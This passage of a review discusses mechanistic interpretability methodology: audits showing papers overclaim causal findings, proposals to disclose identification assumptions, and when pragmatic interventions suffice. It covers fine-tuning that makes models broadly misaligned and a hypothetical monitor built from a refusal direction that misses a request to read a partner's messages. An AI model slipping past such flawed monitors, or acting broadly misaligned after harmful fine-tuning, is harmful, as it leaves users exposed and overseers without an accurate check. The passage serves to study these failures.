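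Costa and Vicente propose repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep its original in-character questionnaire answers, then testing it on new characters and questions. If the model became misaligned but still kept characters distinct and consistent, a shift would be enough to cause misalignment without collapse. If the model did not become misaligned, the extra training might only have limited how much it changed in general, so the experiment would also need a control that preserved the model's answers to an unrelated questionnaire.

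### How papers word their claims

Two audits suggest that interpretability papers often claim more than their methods can show. Joshi and colleagues used the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. They found that 53.5% of the claims used language from a higher rung than the method supported. In a typical case, a patching experiment supports the claim "changing this component changes the behaviour", but the paper says "this component encodes the concept". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the overclaiming.

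The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few words. The study counted "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as claims on the highest rung, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can find the information. Excluding claims that were on that rung only because of such wording lowered the figure to 47%. Language models also did most of the labelling, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. The study is better evidence that readers could misunderstand these papers than that the papers' findings are wrong.

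Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, report two audits, one of 10 papers and one of 30. In neither did they find a section stating the assumptions behind a paper's causal claims. The smaller audit is more informative because one coder searched the main texts, while the coders in the larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Six of the 10 papers discussed their assumptions in part, so a missing section doesn't mean that the researchers ignored the issue. The 10 papers were also not a random sample.

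Lin and Liu also counted how many papers used a test score, such as the size of a patch's effect, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Five of the 10 papers did this fully and three did it partly. In the larger audit, the count was 19 or 26 of 30, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between the two coders.

Under one proposal, researchers would state in their papers whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For a claim that safety training worked through a refusal direction, the list might include three assumptions that researchers can test: the test prompts separate harm from unusual topics, patching the direction does not activate a dormant pathway, and later layers respond to the direction in the same way in both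 models.

Naming features would still require judgement even with better disclosure. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that choosing the variables is a subjective step that comes before any causal analysis, so researchers should explain how they chose their labels as well as share their code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. Both views can be correct, because several explanations can get the same score on a well-defined measure of fit.

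### When a unique explanation is unnecessary

An intervention can be useful even if several explanations fit it. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view and find it in the reply by Wu and colleagues, who consider a direction valuable if it predicts and controls behaviour, whether or not the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

Whether a feature is named correctly doesn't matter when someone can measure the outcome directly. For example, a developer can ablate a direction to reduce misaligned answers, test the model on the kinds of prompts users send, and keep the edit if it works. Similarly, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on 20 latents reduced broad misalignment, whatever those latents represented.

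It is a poor answer when the feature will be used on prompts that weren't tested. Suppose a company built a monitor from the blended direction in the refusal example. The monitor would give its highest score to the request for a poison, but it would give the request to read a partner's messages only half that score, the same as the harmless question about medieval ink. Any threshold low enough to flag the request about messages would also flag the question about ink, and tests on poisons and baking would never reveal the problem. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a test is informative about other prompts only if it rules out explanations that would fail on those prompts. They also suggest that steering may require only a subspace that contains the concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual direction.

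The pragmatic answer also doesn't cover explanations of why training worked, because developers use those explanations to decide how to change the data. If the direction behind broad misalignment represents a malicious character, giving the model an innocent reason for the bad answers should reduce the misalignment. If it represents a provocative style of writing, rewriting the answers in a neutral tone should reduce it. Ablating the direction in the finished model would give the same result in both cases.
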